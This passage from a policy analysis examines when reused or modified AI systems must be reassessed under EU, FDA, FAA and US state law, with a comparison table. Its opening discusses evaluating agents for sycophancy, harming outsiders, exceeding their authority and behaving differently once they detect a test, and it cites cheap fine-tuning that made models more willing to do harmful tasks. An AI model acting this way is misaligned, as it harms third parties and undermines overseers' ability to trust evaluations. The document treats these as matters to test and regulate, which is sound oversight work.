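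Attacks on outsiders and sycophancy under map-reduce varied so much between models that one model's result is almost useless for predicting another's. Even a newer version from the same developer can differ greatly, as Mythos 5.1 did from Mythos 5.

The evidence on whether one agentic setting predicts another is weaker. Wei and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 in three agent frameworks and found harmful outcomes in 40.0, 45.8 and 48.6 per cent of cases. They attribute the differences to the framework, but a rate of 40 per cent measured on 120 cases has a margin of error of about nine points, so chance may explain them. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports a 15-day simulation by the company Emergence AI in which agents behaved differently among other developers' models than among copies of themselves. Only one population was mixed, so the result is a reason to investigate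 further but does not establish an effect.

The pharmacy company can test its agent more quickly than a small hospital can test a sepsis model, because it does not have to wait for patients. It could copy its ordering system, fill the copy with invented records and run 300 varied tasks. If the agent never exceeded its authority, the company could be 95 per cent confident that it would do so on fewer than 1 per cent of similar tasks. The company would have to count an attempt as a failure even if its access controls blocked it, and compare the results with logs from real use in case the agent had detected the test and behaved differently.

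## Who must reassess, and what triggers it: the law on reuse

The pharmacy company can test its agent before using it, but whether any law requires the test depends on what has changed. Most rules on reuse apply when somebody changes the product or its purpose. Moving an unchanged product to a new place for the same purpose often has no legal effect, even though a pneumonia network can lose accuracy after such a move.

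Under the European Union's AI Act, the *provider* is the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name or builds one for its own use, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system. Most duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include recruitment software and the safety components of some regulated products. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a provider of recruitment software does this check itself, without an outside body. Passing it is therefore not certification in the aviation sense.

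These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies had published only one by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

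### A changed product

The Act calls a change that requires a new assessment a *substantial modification*. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change made after a system is on the market that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. Anyone who makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider and must assess it again.

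CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, applies this to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then also uses the tool to decide promotions, gives it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the tool on the past year's applications, or use the vendor's settings page to lower the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the language model inside the tool with a newer one. Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview. Whether a change counts as substantial depends partly on what the provider planned for in the first assessment, and CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define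 that assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start, but fewer later changes then require a new one.

Small updates can also add up. If ten updates each lowered a tool's accuracy for older applicants by one percentage point, the total loss would be ten points, even if no single update counted as substantial. CERRE suggests that regulators could check periodically for such drift, but warns that the checks would add to companies' costs.

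Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, a company reassessing a modified product can keep the tests and documents for aspects that the modification does not affect. Leveson and Weiss recommend a similar approach for reused software.

#### Modified general-purpose models

The rules on substantial modification apply to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model is usually only one part of such a system. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not specify who is responsible when a company fine-tunes someone else's model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) were meant to fill this gap.

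The law firm CMS's guide *General-purpose AI models* gives the main test for when a company becomes the provider of a model it modifies: whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, it does if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it can use fixed thresholds instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these as a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

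Few companies will reach a third. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a company fine-tunes all of its weights on 150 million. The cost per token is roughly the same in both cases, so the company has used about

150 million / 15 trillion = 1/100,000

of the original computing power. It would have to train on five trillion tokens, about 33,000 times as many, to reach the threshold.

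The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its risk changes. Hahm and colleagues made five models more willing or able to complete harmful tasks by fine-tuning them on harmless ones, almost certainly with far less computing than the one-third threshold. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, drawing on their experience as compliance professionals, and report that the Commission's AI Office has acknowledged it. A company could still meet the main test without meeting the one-third rule of thumb. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and gives the one-third threshold as the example, so a small company could easily conclude that it has nothing to assess.

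The threshold also measures only training. Connecting a chat model to the pharmacy company's ordering system involves no training, so it doesn't count toward the threshold. Even a company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The original developer's later training, by contrast, never creates a new model under the guidelines.

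#### Changed aircraft

US aviation law defines an important change more broadly. Under the *changed product rule*, section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, a company that changes an approved aircraft design must normally meet the safety standards in force when it applies for approval of the change. It can keep to older standards where the change is not significant, where the change does not affect the area in question, or where meeting the newer standards would add little safety or be impractical.

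A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The second condition resembles an assumption of use. If a company converted an airliner into an uncrewed freighter, the assumption that a pilot is aboard would fail. The company would need to meet current standards in every area the change affects, unless it qualified for one of the remaining exceptions. If it designed a completely new freighter, the changed product rule would not apply, because there would be no earlier certification to keep.

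Boeing got the 737 MAX approved as an amendment to a type certificate from the 1960s. The FAA also made an exception that let Boeing keep the older crew-alerting system, because it judged that meeting the newer standard would be impractical. A modern system might have helped the crews in both accidents sort out their alarms, though it might not have prevented the crashes.

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress told the FAA to work with other countries' authorities and re-examine the assumptions behind amended certificates. It also required makers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system, such as MCAS, that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew, and to explain how it can fail. This duty addresses the problem at Boeing more directly than a stricter definition of "significant" would, because people at Boeing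 knew about the danger and the FAA did not.

The AI Act largely does not apply directly to European aircraft. They still go through aviation's own approval system, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

### A changed purpose: a chatbot that screens job applicants

Suppose a developer sells a general chatbot for writing, research and summaries, and has not classed it as high-risk. A recruitment company connects its own software to the chatbot, which receives a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Nobody has changed the model or the chatbot, but the purpose is new, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as high-risk.

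Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk becomes its provider. CERRE reaches this result for an almost identical example. The recruitment company must therefore do its own conformity assessment, which needs evidence that nobody has collected. For instance, the chatbot's developer may know how often it summarises a document correctly, but not whether it ranks equally good candidates lower if they took a career break. The company must also arrange for a person to oversee the rankings.

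The developer stops being the provider of that particular system, but it still has to help. The text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes amendments from July 2026, requires it to cooperate closely with the new provider and, where relevant, to supply:

- enough technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements
- information about known limitations and ways the system can fail
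- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Trade secrets remain protected, so the company should not expect to receive the model's weights or training data. It could reasonably ask what the developer knows about bias in the chatbot's ratings of people, and request enough access to send the chatbot thousands of test CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

A developer can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores the ban still becomes the provider, but this part of the article gives it no right to the documents. It may have a right to them under another part, which requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and access they will provide. That part has no similar exception, and CERRE finds it unclear which part would prevail.

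A developer's ban on a high-risk use counts only if the rest of its material is consistent with the ban. Suppose the terms of service prohibit recruitment, but the developer's website advertises the chatbot with a picture of a manager sorting CVs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would disregard the ban because the advertisement promotes the prohibited use. The chatbot would then count as high-risk from the start, and its developer would be responsible for the assessment. The same would happen if the developer presented the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

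#### When nobody decides to change the purpose

The recruitment company knows it is building a recruitment tool. But suppose another company gives all its employees the chatbot as a general assistant, and personnel staff start using it to summarise CVs. Later some of them ask it for tables comparing candidates' skills and experience. They still choose whom to interview, but the tables may influence their choice. CERRE thinks it is unclear whether this makes the employer a provider, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems.

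Agents make the problem worse. An agent with access to a company's email and files might be told to fill a vacancy, and might then rank the applicants without being told to. According to CERRE, Article 25 is poorly suited to a purpose that comes from a system's own behaviour, because it assumes that somebody made a decision. The draft guidelines extend the high-risk rules to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*. That may settle whether the system is high-risk, but it leaves open whether the agent's supplier or the employer has to assess it.

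#### Medical devices with a new use

US medical device law has a similar trigger. Most AI devices reach the market through a *510(k)* submission, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA regulations require a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for a major change in intended use. Selling an adult sepsis model for use in children would probably require one, because children are a new patient population with different normal heart rates and blood pressures.

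Since 2022, a manufacturer has also been able to ask the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under the FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

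A plan can cover some moves to a new setting. A manufacturer could plan to accept images from another company's scanners or to tune a model differently at each hospital. It could also plan to improve the model for a group of patients within the approved population once it has enough data about them. But the device must keep its intended use, so a plan is poorly suited to extending the device to a completely new population.

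This arrangement suits hospital models fairly well, because it lets the manufacturer set the test before seeing the results. In a plan to tune the model for each hospital, the manufacturer could require every tuned version to catch at least 80 per cent of cases in a local sample. The small hospitals discussed earlier would still struggle to find enough cases.

### The same product and purpose in a new place

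Suppose a hospital uses a model for its approved purpose, on the approved population, but has older scanners and fewer nurses than the hospitals that tested it. The manufacturer does not need to make a new submission to the FDA, because it has changed neither the device nor its intended use. The hospital can test the model locally, as Youssef and colleagues recommend, but device law does not generally require it to.

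Congress has barred the FDA from limiting a doctor's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition in treating a patient, even outside the device's approved purpose. A doctor could use the adult sepsis model on a child without any submission to the FDA. The manufacturer would need to make a submission if it promoted this use, but merely knowing that doctors use the model this way does not count as intending it. The case for this freedom is that the FDA would find it hard to supervise every clinical decision, and doctors often have good reasons to depart from a label. That case is weaker for a model that runs automatically on every patient in a ward, because no doctor has decided that it suits the particular child.

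European law comes closer to making a new place a trigger, because its definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use". Using a tool in Spain changes its purpose if the provider stated that it ranks applicants for shop jobs in Ireland, but not if the provider stated only that it ranks job applicants. The provider writes this statement, so it can decide in advance how many later moves will count as a change of purpose. It should have evidence for everything the statement covers, but for recruitment tools no outside body checks that evidence before sale.

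Before first using most kinds of listed high-risk system, deployers that are public bodies or certain private companies must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights. The assessment has to describe who will be affected, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, all of which depend on the setting. A deployer may still rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, but it must judge for itself whether the cases are similar. An ordinary private employer that buys a recruitment tool generally does not have this duty.

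EU law also exempts some older systems. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment tool that first went on sale in 2026 could therefore reach new private employers in 2029 without a conformity assessment, even if their applicants were very different from those of earlier employers. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

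A system's setting can also change while the system stays in place. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another, from a different vendor, monitors them for deterioration afterwards. The second system uses these ratings to set its alarm limits, which are looser for patients rated low-risk. The first vendor then releases a planned update that makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients.

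Suppose the old version rated 30 per cent of patients high-risk and the new one rates 20 per cent. In a hospital with 1,000 operations a month, 100 more patients would get the looser alarm limits. Those limits may be safe for them, but the second vendor tested its system with the old ratings. The update followed a plan, so it is probably not a substantial modification. The second system has not been modified, but its inputs have changed, much as they would if it had moved to another hospital. The law is unclear about who should test the combination, though only the hospital can see both systems.

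### New uses of an unmodified frontier model

US states have begun to regulate the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in these reports.

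A new use of an unmodified model does not trigger a report. If the pharmacy company turns a chat model into a prescribing agent, neither it nor the model's developer has to file one, because the company is not a frontier developer and the developer has not released anything new. The developer must explain how it decides when a modification is substantial, but it writes that test itself. The law also limits catastrophic risk to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which excludes a wrong dose for one patient.

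The law regulates developers' use of their own models more closely. The largest developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal a new use inside the company, such as letting a model run research without supervision, even if the weights had not changed. The largest developers must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year and report serious incidents.

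New York revised its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's law closely, so the act probably has the same gap. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on oversight by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits take place whether or not anyone has found a new use for a model. They could reveal that a developer's assessment no longer reflects how people use its model, but perhaps many months after a risky use began.

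### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers reassessment | Who must act | Evidence required | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, changed high-risk system | A change not planned in the first assessment that affects compliance or purpose | Whoever makes the change | New conformity assessment, reusing evidence the change does not affect | Small changes may add up unnoticed |
| EU AI Act, changed purpose | A new purpose makes the system high-risk | Whoever changes the purpose | First conformity assessment, usually the company's own for recruitment tools | Purposes that emerge gradually or from an agent's behaviour |
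| EU guidelines, modified general-purpose model | A significant change, usually judged by computing power | The modifier | Documentation of the modification, with more for systemic risk | Cheap fine-tuning, new tools and new instructions |
| US medical devices | A significant change to the device or a major change in intended use | The manufacturer | New submission, or tests under an approved plan | A new hospital, or a doctor's use outside the label |
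| US changed product rule | A change to an approved aircraft design | The company applying for the change | Compliance with current standards, with exceptions | Exceptions can preserve old designs |
| State frontier-model laws | A new or substantially modified model, and regular reviews | The developer | Published reports and frameworks; in Illinois, audits from 2028 | A customer's new use of an unmodified model |

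Aviation's trigger fits reuse best, because a failed assumption makes a change significant even if the hardware change is small. But it works only because an authority can compare the change with a record of the original certification, and a general chatbot has no such record. CERRE identifies this as a basic difficulty in Europe too, since deciding whether a modification is substantial means comparing the system with an assessed starting point, which general-purpose systems lack.

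### Whether the duty should fall on the deployer

Article 25 puts the main burden on the company that finds the new use. The best argument for this is that only that company knows the setting. The chatbot's developer cannot know whether the recruitment company will reject the bottom half of every shortlist automatically or have someone read each CV. CERRE adds that a provider with many customers may find it difficult or impossible to monitor all the ways they use its developer interface. Making the developer responsible for every use might also lead it to prohibit useful ones, or to read its customers' confidential data to see what they were doing.

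The rule also makes the company that decides whether to take the risk pay for the assessment. If screening applicants safely with the chatbot would cost the recruitment company more than it would save, the company can keep its human screeners. A developer that had to pay for the assessment would probably spread the cost over all its customers, including those who only use the chatbot to write letters.

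The main objection is that the company needs to understand the model as well as the setting to assess the system, and suppliers may not tell it much. Endal and colleagues complain that poor communication from vendors makes thorough assessments difficult. In one of their cases, an IT company that sells a platform of chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 struggled to get the documentation it wanted. It turned out not to need the documentation because it had excluded high-risk uses in its terms and by technical means, but a customer with a high-risk use would have needed it.

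The same case also shows that each company in the chain has a reason to describe its role as narrowly as possible, since mistakes with high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. Endal and colleagues also describe Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform lets banks and insurers build agents. On legal advice, it regards itself as a distributor in most cases, partly because it does not alter the underlying models and excludes high-risk uses. That may well be correct. But if the model's developer also excludes those uses, a small insurer that builds a high-risk agent on the platform could have to do the whole assessment while having the least information.

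CERRE is more worried about overloading deployers and wants routine changes to stay outside the rules. Its analysis is part of a series supported by members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter duties, though CERRE states that its authors work independently. The concern is reasonable for the employee who summarises a CV, but less persuasive for a company that sells automated hiring, because rejected applicants cannot inspect the system or influence how carefully anyone tests it.

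Dividing the work seems better than giving all of it to either side. The company with the new use should assess whatever depends on its setting, and the supplier should provide what it already knows about the model. The 2026 amendments to Article 25 move toward this division by listing what a supplier must hand over. The exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk uses weakens it, because adding a prohibition to a contract takes little effort. Regulators could allow the exception only to suppliers that also take reasonable technical steps to prevent those uses, a possibility that CERRE leaves open.

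The Act also does not appear to require the new provider to tell the original one about a modification or a new purpose. The chatbot's developer might discover that it ranks applicants with foreign names lower, but not know which customers to warn. The FAA's circular on reusable software avoids this problem with its list of users. If there were a similar list for high-risk uses of general-purpose systems, the recruitment company would only need to send its supplier one message.
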